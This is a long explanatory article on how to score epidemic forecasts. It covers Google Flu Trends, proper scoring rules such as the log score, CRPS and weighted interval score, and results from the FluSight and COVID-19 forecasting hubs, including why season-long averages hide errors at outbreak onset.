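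Some analysts treat the highest values in a record as errors and clip them at, say, the 95th percentile, which can remove outbreaks from the data. Suppose a district has nine quiet seasons that peak at 35 cases and one season like the worked example. The seven outbreak weeks are 4.4% of the 160 weeks, so clipping reduces all of them to 35. A forecast that matches the clipped record perfectly has an R-squared of 1.00 on that record and 0.87 on the true counts, but it misses the only outbreak in ten seasons. Counting the outbreak weeks before and after cleaning the data would show that clipping had removed them.

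### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, launched in November 2008, was a nowcast, designed to estimate current flu activity sooner than CDC could report it. It estimated the percentage of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, a figure CDC gathers from a network of clinics and publishes one to two weeks late.

In *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) counted how often people in the United States used each of the 50 million most common search queries every week. They ranked the queries by how well each one, on its own, matched CDC's figures in nine regions. Adding together the top 45 gave the best result on weeks held out from the fitting.

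Ginsberg and colleagues fitted their final model to 1,152 data points, 128 weeks in each of nine regions, and its average correlation with CDC's figures was 0.90. On 42 later weeks per region, held out from every earlier step, it was 0.97. This was a fair test by the usual standards, because it was out of sample and within regions. But the later weeks came from one more ordinary winter, and the model had been fitted only to ordinary winters. CDC published no regional figures outside the flu season, so the researchers had left those weeks out.

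Searching 50 million queries for ones that track flu also finds queries that follow winter. Of the 55 queries ranked just below the top 45, 19 had nothing to do with flu, and some were about high school basketball. Accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers added the 81st query, "oscar nominations". They kept only the top 45, which all concerned illness, but many were about complications and colds, which are also common in winter. They warned that public alarm or a drug recall could cause false alerts.

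A new flu virus, H1N1, spread through the United States in April 2009, well outside the usual season. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared Google's estimates with official figures over ten seasons. Added up over the weeks of the spring wave, the share of visits that were for flu-like illness exceeded its normal baseline by 10.3 percentage points. Google's original model showed an excess of 0.3 points, so it effectively missed the first wave of the pandemic.

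Yet the squared correlation between the weekly estimates and the official figures in those months was 0.91. Olson and colleagues call this R², but they calculated it by regressing one series on the other. The estimates rose and fell at the right times but by far too little. In New York City, a rise of one percentage point in flu-like visits went with a rise of only 0.05 in Google's estimate. In the invented district, a forecast this flat would rise from 10 cases to 13 when the true count reached 70. Its squared correlation could still be 1.00, but its R-squared would be −0.81.

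Google replaced the model in September 2009 with one that used about 160 queries, more of them about flu symptoms, and fitted it to data that included the pandemic's first months. Olson and colleagues' national figures show how little the squared correlation had to do with getting the size right:

| Period and model | Squared correlation | Estimated excess as a share of observed excess |
|---|---|---|
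| Spring 2009, original model | 0.91 | 3% |
| Spring 2009, updated model (fitted afterwards) | 0.84 | 94% |
| Autumn 2009, updated model | 0.98 | 74% |
| 2012–13 season, updated model | 0.90 | 268% |

For spring 2009, the model that missed the wave has a higher squared correlation than the one that captured it.

Two years earlier, a team from Google and CDC had reached a more favorable conclusion. In *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) reported that the original model had a correlation of 0.91 over the whole pandemic, about the same as in previous years, and concluded that it had performed well. Its correlation in the first wave alone was only 0.29. The overall correlation was high because the much larger autumn wave dominated it. They also reported that the RMSE tripled during the pandemic, from 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points.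 The updated model had a correlation of 0.95 in the first wave, but this was an in-sample result because Google had fitted the model to those months.

A correlation of 0.29 gives a squared correlation of 0.08, whereas Olson and colleagues found 0.91 for the same model over almost the same months. The most likely reason is that Cook and colleagues left out the weeks of April 27 and May 3 because of the intense media coverage. Visits for flu-like illness had just jumped across much of the country, and two extreme weeks can largely determine a correlation calculated over four months. Leaving them out also meant that the evaluation missed the onset, which an early warning system is supposed to detect.

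In 2012–13, Google's estimates were too high instead. The national estimate peaked at 10.6% of doctor visits, against an official 6.1%. It crossed the epidemic threshold eight weeks before the official figures did and peaked three weeks after them. Google's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. Yet the squared correlation for the 2012–13 season was 0.90. Olson and colleagues concluded that simple correlation was inadequate, and recommended also comparing the timing of the onset and peak and the total size of the epidemic.

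Google's estimates also did not beat a simple model based on recent counts. Lampos and colleagues, two of whom worked on Google's Flu Trends team, rebuilt the original method and tested it on five seasons. Its error averaged 20.4% of the true value. A model that used only CDC figures at least two weeks old averaged 14.3% over the last four of those seasons.

Google stopped publishing its Flu Trends estimates in 2015. Kandula and Shaman (2019) argue in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* that critics judged them too harshly. Earlier studies had compared the estimates with CDC's final figures, but officials making decisions at the time had only CDC's first release, which also contained errors. Outside 2012–13, Google's mean squared error was about 2.5 times that of the first release, which is reasonable for an estimate that arrives a week earlier. In 2012–13, however, it was 33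 times as large, and people who rely on early warning need it to be reliable every season.

### What later search-based models changed

The most important change was to include recent official figures in the model. Google's original method used only searches, so it had no way to correct its estimates when people began searching differently. Kandula and Shaman corrected Google's published estimates using the flu figures and search estimates from the previous three weeks. This reduced the mean squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13, so a fairly simple correction would have prevented most of the worst failure.

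Researchers also began to update the weight of each query frequently. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO (2015)* describes a model that combines past flu activity with search terms and reselects the terms every week. With past flu activity included, it used only 14 of 100 candidate terms in an average week. *Improved Real-Time Influenza Surveillance* describes a later version for eight Latin American countries, recalibrated every week on the latest two years of data. The researchers tested it out of sample in each country against a model that used only past flu counts, a comparison that Google's original evaluation lacked.

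Searches seem to add information when researchers use them this way. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* reports that adding Flu Trends to past flu levels reduced the out-of-sample MAE by 16.0% to 52.7%, depending on the length of the training period. When official figures were two weeks old, Lampos and colleagues reduced the average error from 14.3% to 7.3% by adding a better search model.

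Some of the old problems remained. In 2012–13, a group of queries centred on "nba injury report" had 62% of the influence on that search model's estimates, because professional basketball also happens in winter. A high correlation could also hide large errors at the peak. For the 2009–10 season, another of their search models, which gave each query its own weight, had a correlation of 0.99 with the official figures, compared with 0.97 for the rebuilt Google method. But in the nine peak weeks, its average error was 29.9%, compared with 7.8% for the Google method.

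A search term that correlates strongly with case counts or admissions also may not improve a forecast that already uses recent counts. *Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting (2025)* reports that Google searches for COVID-19 terms and symptoms correlated strongly with hospital admissions. But adding them to the model helped only marginally while admissions were rising, and made forecasts worse at the peak and during the decline.

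### When a high R-squared is informative

A high R-squared is good evidence of forecasting skill if the score comes from weeks after the model was fitted, from a single place, and is clearly above what the persistence forecast scores on the same weeks. How far above matters more than the R-squared itself. Scoring against persistence instead of the mean gives the share of the persistence forecast's error that a forecaster removes, which follows from R-squared and r:

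Share of persistence error removed = 1 − (1 − R-squared) / (2(1 − r))

When the correlation between successive weekly counts is 0.95, a forecast that repeats last week's count has an R-squared of about 0.90. A forecast with an R-squared of 0.95 has half the squared error of that baseline, and one with 0.99 has a tenth. The difference between 0.90 and 0.95 is therefore larger than it looks in a table of results.

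The same formula works at longer horizons if r is the correlation between weeks that far apart. If counts four weeks apart have a correlation of 0.5, the persistence forecast scores zero, and a forecast that scores 0.60 removes 60% of the persistence forecast's error. That is a greater improvement than scoring 0.92 one week ahead when r is 0.95, which removes 20%.

Even a forecast that passes all these tests may be poor at the start of an outbreak. The forecast that stayed at 10 cases through weeks 4 and 5 still had 38% less error over the season than the persistence forecast. A health department that wants early warning should also ask for the errors in the weeks around each onset and the date the forecast first crossed the outbreak threshold.

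## Scoring forecasts that state their uncertainty

R-squared, RMSE and MAE use only one predicted number per week, so they don't measure how sure the forecaster was. Suppose two forecasters both predict 40 cases for next week. One is 90% sure the count will fall between 35 and 45, and the other is 90% sure only that it will fall between 10 and 100. They get the same R-squared whatever happens, although a hospital manager who trusted the more confident forecaster would see little reason to keep spare beds.

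A forecaster also gains nothing on error measures by knowing that a middle value is unlikely. If an epidemiologist expects either 10 or 100 cases a week, with equal probability, a prediction of 55 will be off by 45 either way, and a prediction of 10 will also be off by 45 on average.

Organisers who collect probabilities instead need a rule for comparing a whole set of them with the one count that officials eventually report.

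### Proper scoring rules

Scoring forecasters by the probability they gave to whatever happened rewards them for exaggerating their confidence. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance that cases will rise next week. If they report 70%, their expected score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If they report 100%, it is 0.70.

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can't expect to do better than by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. The logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to what happened, is strictly proper. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening expects to score −0.61 by reporting 70% and −0.76 by reporting 90%, where closer to zero is better. Reporting 100% has an expected score of minus infinity, because the forecaster believes there is a 30%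 chance of an outcome that the report gave no chance.

FluSight used an improper score up to the 2018–19 season, as Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) note in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*. Teams divided their probability among bins, each covering a small range of flu activity, and the score counted the probability in the correct bin and a few bins on either side. This was meant to measure accuracy that matters in practice, but it could reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose there are three bins, low, medium and high, with a tolerance of one bin either way. A forecaster who believes the probabilities are 40% low, 20% medium and 40% high can guarantee a perfect score by reporting 100% on medium, but reporting those beliefs gets a perfect score only if the outcome is medium.

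### The log score and the CRPS

The log score is the rule that fixed the exaggeration problem:

Log score = log(probability given to the observed outcome)

The logarithmic score is minus infinity when a forecaster gave the observed outcome zero probability, and one such week makes the average for the whole season minus infinity. FluSight's organisers therefore cut the score off at −10, which, strictly speaking, makes it improper.

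The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) avoids this problem:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1(x ≥ y))² dx

Here y is the observed count, F(x) is the forecaster's probability that the count will be x or lower, and 1(x ≥ y) is 1 if the observed count was x or lower and 0 otherwise. The formula squares the difference between F(x) and 1(x ≥ y) for every possible x and adds up the results. Lower scores are better.

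An epidemiologist who thinks 10 cases and 100 cases are equally likely gives a 50% chance of "x or lower" for every x between 10 and 100. Once the outcome is known, "x or lower" is either true (1) or false (0), so the gap is always 0.5. Here the CRPS is the squared gap, 0.25, multiplied by the range of 90 cases, which is 22.5 whichever outcome occurs. For a single-number forecast, the CRPS is the absolute error, so predicting 55 scores 45, twice the penalty for stating the uncertainty.

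The log score and the CRPS can rank forecasts differently when the outcome is a surprise. Bracher and colleagues compare forecast F, which has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, with forecast G, which has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. If 190 cases occur, F has the better log score (−9.37 against −9.69) because its wider spread leaves slightly more probability at 190. G has the better weighted interval score, a close approximation to the CRPS (88.9 against 105.3, according to their 2022 *Correction*), because most of its probability lies closer to 190.

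Bracher and colleagues argue that G would have been more useful to a hospital, since a planner preparing for its pessimistic case would have had 128 beds ready, compared with 118 under F. In *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022) also use hospital beds as their example, but suggest that the log score might be the prudent choice, because it penalises overconfidence far more heavily and a hospital might prefer too much caution to too little. The two arguments are compatible, since G's advantage is that its centre was closer to the actual number, while the log score is better at identifying forecasters whose ranges are too narrow.

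Two models from the 2016–17 FluSight season made fairly accurate central predictions and did well on the CRPS, but their distributions were too narrow and their log scores were exceptionally poor. However, the same three of the 26 models were best on every score that Bracher and colleagues tried.

### The interval score and the WIS

A log score needs a probability for the exact outcome. This is awkward to collect in a new epidemic, because the ranges of values (bins) that suit a small state in a quiet week don't suit a large state at its peak. The COVID-19 forecasting hubs avoided this problem by asking for a median and prediction intervals, and FluSight now does the same.

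For one central interval from l to u with a stated probability of 1 − α, the interval score is:

Interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the observed count falls outside the interval)

The distance from the interval is zero if the count falls inside it. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each case by which the count falls outside adds a penalty of 20 points. For a 50% interval, α is 0.5 and each case adds only 4 points, because the forecaster expected the count to fall outside half the time.

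The WIS combines K intervals with the median m:

WIS = [½ × |y − m| + Σ (α/2) × interval score] / (K + ½)

The sum runs over the K intervals, each with its own α. With many evenly spaced intervals, the WIS approaches the CRPS, and in 2016–17 the two agreed almost perfectly. Both scores are measured in cases, like the MAE.

Suppose a forecaster gives a median of 40 cases and a single 90% interval of 20 to 70. If 40 cases occur, the median is exactly right and the interval score is the interval's width, 50. The weighted interval score (WIS) is then 0.05 × 50 / 1.5 = 1.67. If 100 cases occur, the median is 60 too low, which adds 0.5 × 60 = 30. The count is 30 above the interval, so the interval score is 50 + 20 × 30 = 650, which adds 0.05 × 650 = 32.5. The total of 62.5 divided by 1.5 gives a WIS of 41.7.

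The weighted interval score (WIS) is the sum of three penalties: one for the width of the intervals, one for predicting too little and one for predicting too much. The median's error counts towards the second penalty if the median was too low and the third if it was too high.

| Observed cases | Width | Underprediction | Overprediction | WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 0 | 16.7 | 18.3 |
| 40 | 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 1.7 |
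| 70 | 1.7 | 10.0 | 0 | 11.7 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 40.0 | 0 | 41.7 |

Inside the interval, each case further from the median adds a third of a point. Outside it, each case adds a full point.

The two forecasters who both predicted 40 now get different scores. If 40 cases occur, the confident one (35 to 45) scores 0.3 and the cautious one (10 to 100) scores 3.0. If 100 cases occur, they score 57 and 23. The narrower range therefore improves the score by 2.7 in the first case and worsens it by 34 in the second.

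The split also helps explain why one model does better than another. Bracher and colleagues compared two statistical models on one-week-ahead flu forecasts for 2016–17. The models' intervals were about equally wide, but one model had an average WIS of 0.25 percentage points and the other 0.35. The difference came almost entirely from observations that fell outside the intervals. Bosse and colleagues warn against taking the split as proof of bias, because a well-calibrated forecaster can still have more underprediction than overprediction.

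### Coverage, calibration and sharpness

The coverage of a forecaster's 90% intervals is the share of observations that fall inside them. If it is far below 90%, the forecaster is overconfident. Suppose Forecasts A and B in the worked example both have 90% intervals reaching 10 cases either side of the median. A's intervals contain the observed count in 14 of the 16 weeks, or 88%, which is as close to 90% as 16 weeks allow. B's contain it in 12 weeks, or 75%. A's coverage is clearly better, but its two misses are in weeks 5 and 6, the onset and the week after it.

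Average coverage over a season can hide much lower coverage while an outbreak is growing. Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, measured the coverage of the FluSight ensemble, CDC's combination of the submitted forecasts. In 2022–23, its one-week-ahead 95% intervals contained 86% of state counts over the season, but only 29% in the worst week, in late November, when admissions were climbing steeply. Its four-week-ahead intervals contained 78% over the season and 15% in the worst week. Only one model kept its coverage above 80% from October to January. It used human judgement, and it had not submitted enough forecasts to qualify for the main comparison.

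Coverage is one test of calibration, which means that events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. Another test is a histogram of where each observation fell in the forecaster's distribution, from the bottom (0) to the top (1). The histogram should be roughly flat. Too many observations at the two ends mean the intervals were too narrow, and a hump in the middle means they were too wide.

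Sharpness is how narrow the intervals are, regardless of what happened. The usual advice, which Bosse and colleagues repeat, is to be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated. Neither quality is much use alone. A forecaster could get exactly 90% coverage by predicting between zero and a million cases in nine weeks out of ten and an impossible range in the tenth. Someone who issued the same range every week, based on all past weeks, could be well calibrated over many years and never warn of an outbreak.

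A proper score combines calibration and sharpness, so it can rank models differently than coverage does. Of the two 2016–17 models above, the one with the better WIS had 80% intervals that contained every observation, while the other's contained 88%, which is closer to the target.

### Relative WIS

Relative WIS divides a model's average WIS by that of a baseline, normally the persistence forecast, so a value below 1 means the model beat the baseline. In the worked example, with intervals of 10 cases either side, Forecast A (the persistence forecast) has an average WIS of 4.0 and Forecast B has 6.3, so B's relative WIS is 1.57.

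When teams miss some weeks, hubs compare every pair of models on the forecasts that both submitted and take the ratio of their average scores. They then divide the geometric mean of each model's ratios by the baseline's geometric mean. If no forecasts are missing, this equals the model's average score divided by the baseline's.

This makes the comparison fairer, but a team can still benefit from missing the right weeks. Suppose the team behind Forecast B submitted nothing for weeks 5 to 8, when its forecasts would have been far too high. Its average WIS would fall from 6.3 to 1.2. Dividing that by A's average over the full season gives a ratio of 0.31, which greatly overstates B's performance. Using only the twelve shared weeks gives 0.47, which still makes B look twice as good as persistence, although it lost to persistence over the full season. FluSight requires teams to submit at least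 75% of the forecasts to be included, and B would still qualify with exactly 75%, or twelve of the sixteen weeks.

### How FluSight forecasts have scored

Mathis and colleagues found that 6 of 23 models beat the baseline in 2021–22 and 12 of 18 did in 2022–23. The winners include CDC's own ensemble, and the totals include both the ensemble and the baseline itself. Among models that outside teams submitted, 5 of 21 beat the baseline in the first season and 11 of 16 did in the second. The 2021–22 season was unusual because hospitals had only just begun mandatory reporting, which left teams little history to work from, and because admissions rose again in spring.

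Some models scored worse than the baseline because their intervals were too narrow. In 2021–22, a model from a Northeastern University group had a lower median error than the baseline (22.3 admissions against 24.1), but its 95% intervals contained only 63% of observations and its relative WIS was 1.02, slightly worse than the baseline. The group submitted 91% of the forecasts, so the two median errors don't cover exactly the same targets. A year later, the same group's model had the best relative WIS of any model, 0.61.

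For 2023–24, CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* reports that 19 of 28 submitted models beat the baseline and that the ensemble beat all but one of the 28. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, cover the three seasons to 2024–25. Their figures and those of Mathis and colleagues give this record for states and territories:

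| Season | Ensemble's relative WIS | Ensemble's 95% coverage | Baseline's 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 0.82 | 86% | 83% |
| 2022–23 | 0.77 | 81% | 74% |
| 2023–24 | 0.74 | 92% | 86% |
| 2024–25 | 0.60 | 91% | 78% |

By relative WIS, 2024–25 looks like the ensemble's best season, even though its forecasts were further from the truth and its actual WIS rose from 43 to 75. Relative WIS improved because the baseline's WIS rose more, from 57 to 125. The baseline forecasts no change, so it did very badly in a season with several peaks and rapid changes.

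Frutos and colleagues also tested whether CDC could improve the ensemble by giving more weight to models with a good WIS over the previous two, four or six weeks. In every season, at least one weighted version beat the plain median of all the models, but not always the same one. Some weighted versions did much worse. In 2022–23, the national ensemble that averaged models using weights based on their WIS over the previous six weeks had a WIS 3.6 times that of the plain median and 2.5 times that of the baseline. Frutos and colleagues concluded that the plain median may be the better choice for now.

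*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten seasons between 2014–15 and 2024–25, using the log score for the earlier seasons and the relative weighted interval score (WIS) for the later ones. No type of model was consistently best. Before the pandemic, statistical models generally did better than machine-learning models and simulations of transmission, but they have not since. The ensemble was among the top forecasts every year. Teams that had taken part for longer tended to be more accurate, and the association was significant in four seasons. This may be because teams improve with practice or because weaker teams drop out.

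Small differences between the leading models probably mean little. Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, found that in 2024–25 the standard deviation of a model's scores was routinely larger than its mean, so a few very bad weeks could decide the ranking. The best model that season had a mean WIS of 128.6 on one dashboard, compared with 140.8 for the ensemble. Delphi also reran one of its own models on the final, corrected admissions data, and this change alone improved its score by about 20%, roughly twice the gap between the best model and the ensemble. Testing whether differences between models are significant is difficult because forecasts for neighbouring weeks and states tend to have correlated errors.

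### AI-written and pretrained models

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes a Google system in which a language model writes forecasting code and a search keeps the versions that score best. The researchers tested it on US COVID-19 hospital admissions for 2024–25, choosing a model for each period by its performance over the previous six weeks. Its average WIS was 26, compared with 29 for the official COVID-19 ensemble. In a separate three-week test, 14 strategies beat the ensemble, and 10 of them were hybrids the system made by combining two existing models.

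Both tests were retrospective, but Google has since submitted forecasts in real time. Google Research (2026) reports submitting weekly flu forecasts for every state from November 2025, later joining the COVID-19 hub, and ranking at or near the top of both public leaderboards by late April. The researcher who runs the leaderboards is a consultant on the project, but FluSight's forecasts are public, so others can check the ranking. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) lists Google among the teams contributing to its forecast.

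Other groups use foundation models, which learn from a very large number of time series and then forecast new ones without further training. Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026), in *Chronos-2*, tested Amazon's model against RespiCast, Europe's counterpart to FluSight, and report that it matched or beat specialised methods across infectious disease and three other fields. They trained it to minimise quantile loss, which is very close to the score that hubs use, because the WIS is, apart from a factor of two, an average of quantile losses. This is a sensible choice if the WIS measures what users need.

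*Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (2026) found time series foundation models highly effective at forecasting US flu one to four weeks ahead, especially after pretraining on large or related datasets. It compared only point forecasts, so its results can't show how the models would rank in FluSight, which also scores uncertainty.

*Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (Lemaitre and Lessler, 2026) adapts the technique behind image generators by treating a flu season as a picture, with weeks along one side and states along the other. In live forecasting for FluSight 2024–25, the model ranked first of 36 on average WIS because its medians were the most accurate of any model. But its 50% intervals contained only 15% of observations, and its 90% intervals only 53%. A planner who used the top of its 90% interval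 as a worst case would very often have seen that level exceeded.

### Large places, high weeks and alarms

The same model ranked eleventh for relative WIS. A plain average includes every forecast a team submitted, while relative WIS compares teams on the forecasts they have in common, so part of the gap may come from which weeks and places the model covered. The ensemble's ranking also depends on the method. Lemaitre and Lessler ranked it 20th of 43 by total WIS in 2024–25. Hines and colleagues used relative WIS on the logarithms of the counts, to reduce the influence of large numbers, and ranked it among the best.

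The WIS is measured in cases, so places and weeks with many cases dominate a simple average. In 2024–25, the ensemble's average WIS was 75 for a state or territory and 2,828 for the whole country. If CDC averaged all 53 places, the national forecast would account for about 42% of the total and raise the average from 75 to about 127. CDC leaves national forecasts out of its summaries for this reason, but California still counts for far more than Alaska, which can hide poor forecasts for small places. In 2023–24, relative WIS was generally better in populous states such as Texas and California than in places like Alaska and Puerto Rico.

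Bracher and colleagues defend weighting errors by their absolute size. They argue that predicting 200 deaths when 400 occur is a worse mistake than predicting 2 when 4 occur, and a percentage error would treat them alike. This is a good argument for a national agency deciding where to send supplies but a weaker one for early warning, because an outbreak's first weeks count for little in the average, as they do in R-squared. Delphi's models had errors about twice as large at the peak as before or after it.

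A good WIS also doesn't show whether an alarm would have sounded. In week 5 of the worked example, when the outbreak begins, Forecast A has a median of 20 with an interval of 10 to 30, and Forecast B has a median of 60 with an interval of 50 to 70. The district reports 40 cases, which is the outbreak threshold. Both medians are off by 20 cases and both intervals miss by 10, so both forecasts have a WIS of 14. Only an official relying on B would have raised the alarm.

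This can happen because the CRPS adds up the squared gaps at every possible count x, and the outbreak threshold is only one of those counts. The squared gap at each x measures how well the forecaster judged the chance of a count of x or lower. An official who cares mainly about whether cases reach 40 can score that one probability with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). In week 5, A's forecaster gave at most a 5% chance of 40 cases or more, for a Brier score of at least 0.90, while B's gave at least 95%, for a score of at most 0.0025.

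## What season-long averages hide about periods of growth

Forecast A, the persistence forecast, misses by 7.5 cases on average over the sixteen weeks of the worked example. In weeks 4 to 7, while cases are rising, it misses by 15. The season's average hides this because it includes many quiet weeks, which almost any forecast gets right.

### 9.7 million forecasts of COVID-19 cases

The largest demonstration with real forecasts is *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024), which evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases that 24 teams sent to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub between August 2020 and December 2021. The forecasts were for one to four weeks ahead, and 9.4 million of them were for counties. The researchers left out teams that forecast too few places or took part in fewer than half of the weeks, which removed about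 a third of the submitted forecasts. They measured each model's coverage and its WIS relative to the persistence forecast.

They also sorted every week in every state into one of four phases, using estimates of the effective reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects at that time. A week was "increasing" if this number had a 90% probability of being above 1, and "decreasing" if it had a 90% probability of being below 1. Weeks between an increasing and a decreasing phase were peaks, and weeks between a decreasing and an increasing phase were nadirs. A brief dip during a rise still counted as part of it. Scores grow with the number of cases, so they adjusted for case counts before comparing phases.

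The hub's ensemble, which took the median of the submitted forecasts, beat the persistence forecast over the whole period and in each of the four phases. But coverage of the 95% intervals fell below 50% in the growth phases of three waves: winter 2020, Delta and Omicron. In November 2020, coverage was below 50% even for the ensemble's state forecasts one week ahead. After repeated failures of this kind, CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. For the last set it posted, the reported count fell outside the ensemble's 95% interval in most places at every horizon.

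Teams generally predicted too few cases during increases and too many during decreases. The ensemble often predicted a rise, but a slower one than occurred. It could still beat the baseline because the baseline, a persistence forecast, predicts no rise at all. The baseline beat most individual models in the increasing and decreasing phases because its intervals were wider. Lopez and colleagues write in their abstract that most case forecasts outperformed the baseline, but they counted only seven models that did so for states and 11 for the country as a whole.

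One model, LNQ-ens1, had coverage close to 95% in all four phases. However, its team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta and Omicron waves, which were two of the three periods in which the other models failed.

### Errors around the peak

Australian forecasters had similar trouble. Moss, Tobin and colleagues (2026) evaluated about 100,000 of their own predictions of daily cases, made for the eight states and territories between July 2020 and December 2022, in *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response*. Up to four teams contributed, and the group met weekly to decide which models to include in the ensemble. The ensemble was the best or second-best forecast about two thirds of the time.

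The forecasts' coverage was excellent while Australia was suppressing the virus and case counts were low, with almost exactly half of the observations inside the 50% intervals. When Omicron BA.1 arrived, just as the country reopened, the forecasts were overconfident, first too low and then too high, and they put the peak about two weeks too late. Over the larger waves, forecasts made two to four weeks before a peak were more often too low than too high, and those made within a week of the peak tended to be too high.

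In early June 2022 case counts were falling, and the same group's models predicted that they would keep falling. On June 16 the group received genomic data from New South Wales and used it to estimate how much more transmissible the BA.5 variant was. Their next forecasts predicted a rise in every state and territory, although reported cases showed no such trend. Cases began to rise later that month. Moss and colleagues say the forecasts helped convince officials that the decline would not last. This warning was probably one of the most useful things the group did, but it has almost no influence on a mean over 100,000 predictions.

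Averages can also hide where an improvement came from. Gibson, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation*, propose a correction called epimodulation, which imitates the way an epidemic runs out of people to infect. It multiplies each forecast by a factor between 0 and 1:

Adjusted forecast = forecast × exp(−θ × sum of the forecast values)

The larger the predicted epidemic, the more the factor shrinks it. The researchers choose θ by checking which value would have most improved earlier forecasts. In a simulated epidemic, θ stayed at zero until the first wave began to slow.

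Gibson and colleagues added this correction to three simple statistical models of US COVID-19 hospital admissions. It reduced the MAE by 10.2% on average over three years and by 20.7% during the first Omicron wave. By their figures, roughly half of the improvement came from about nine of the 153 weeks. For influenza, the reductions were 19.5% overall and 25.5% in the 2022–23 wave. Applying the correction to the COVID-19 hub's ensemble improved its forecasts by 5.2% overall and by 10.0% before and during peaks.

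These were retrospective tests, and the gains were much larger four weeks ahead than one week ahead, where one of the three models got slightly worse. More importantly for early warning, the factor can never exceed 1, so the method can lower a forecast but never raise it. That helps a hospital manager whose model keeps predicting growth past the peak, but it can't correct a forecast that is too low at the onset.

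### Scoring on the log scale

One remedy, recommended by Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, is to score forecasts on a logarithmic scale as well as on the original counts. After taking the natural logarithm of both the forecast and the observed count, a forecast of 10 when 20 cases occur has an error of 0.69, while a forecast of 1,000 when 1,100 occur has an error of 0.10. In cases, the errors are 10 and 100. The log error is close to a percentage error when the forecast is nearly right.

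It also measures how well the forecaster predicted growth. If cases grow at an average rate r per week from a known starting count, the count after t weeks is the starting count times exp(rt). Taking logs cancels the starting count, so:

Log error = t × |forecast growth rate − actual growth rate|

Measuring forecast error in cases penalises a forecaster more for overestimating growth than for underestimating it by the same proportion. Suppose an outbreak doubles every week from 10 cases, reaching 80 after three weeks. A forecaster who expects growth by a factor of 1.6 a week predicts 41 cases, and one who expects a factor of 2.5 predicts 156. Both misjudged the weekly factor by the same proportion, and both have a log error of 0.67, but the low forecast is off by 39 cases and the high one by 76.

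The log scale reverses the ranking of the two forecasts in the worked example:

| | Mean absolute error (cases) | Mean log error |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast A | 7.5 | 0.24 |
| Forecast B | 8.1 | 0.13 |
| Exact except for 10 cases in weeks 4 and 5 | 2.5 | 0.13 |

In week 5, Forecasts A and B are both off by 20 cases, but A predicted half the true count and B predicted one and a half times it, so their log errors are 0.69 and 0.41. The forecast in the last row missed the onset and got everything else right. Its error in cases is less than a third of B's, but on the log scale their errors are almost equal. The log scale is an improvement, but a health department that wanted a warning would still strongly prefer B.

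Bosse and colleagues scored seven models from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub on both raw counts and a log scale, covering cases and deaths in 32 countries. In Germany, the ensemble's failure to predict the rise in cases in July 2021 hardly affected its weighted interval score (WIS) on raw counts but had a much larger effect on the log scale. Overshooting the May 2022 peak was a large error on raw counts and a smaller one on the log scale. The hub's ensemble ranked first on both scales. On the log scale, a model that tended to overshoot moved up the ranking, and the persistence baseline moved down for cases because its prediction intervals often reached zero, which made them extremely wide in relative terms.

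Very small counts are a problem for log-scale scoring. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so analysts usually add 1 to every count. A forecast of no cases when one occurs then has the same log error as a forecast of 199 when 399 occur. Adding a larger number, such as 10, reduces the influence of weeks with very few cases. The researchers present the log scale as a complement to scoring on raw case counts. They include Johannes Bracher, who had earlier defended weighting errors by their absolute size.

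Taking the logarithm of the forecast and the count before scoring keeps the score proper, because it only changes the quantity being forecast. Taking the logarithm of the finished scores instead makes them improper, and in one simulation a forecaster could then improve the expected result by reporting a spread about 10% too narrow.

### Weighting weeks by how fast cases rose

Another remedy keeps errors in cases but gives more weight to weeks of growth. Craddock, Wertheim and colleagues (2026), in *Early warning of Mpox outbreaks in U.S. jurisdictions*, use it to judge two-week-ahead forecasts for eight US cities, counties and states. Each week's weight is its rise, meaning the increase in smoothed cases from the week before, or zero if cases did not increase:

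Slope-weighted RMSE = √[ Σ (rise × squared error) / Σ rise ]

Their model predicts cases in each place from the counts in all eight places over the previous 25 weeks, using the lasso to discard inputs that don't help. They compared it with a similar model that used only a place's own past counts, and with a naive forecast that repeated the average of the latest four weeks. Over 42 weeks of 2024, the slope-weighted RMSE was 1.75 cases for the new model, 2.00 for the single-place model and 2.11 for the naive forecast. The researchers report improvements of 12% over the single-place model and 16% over the naive forecast.

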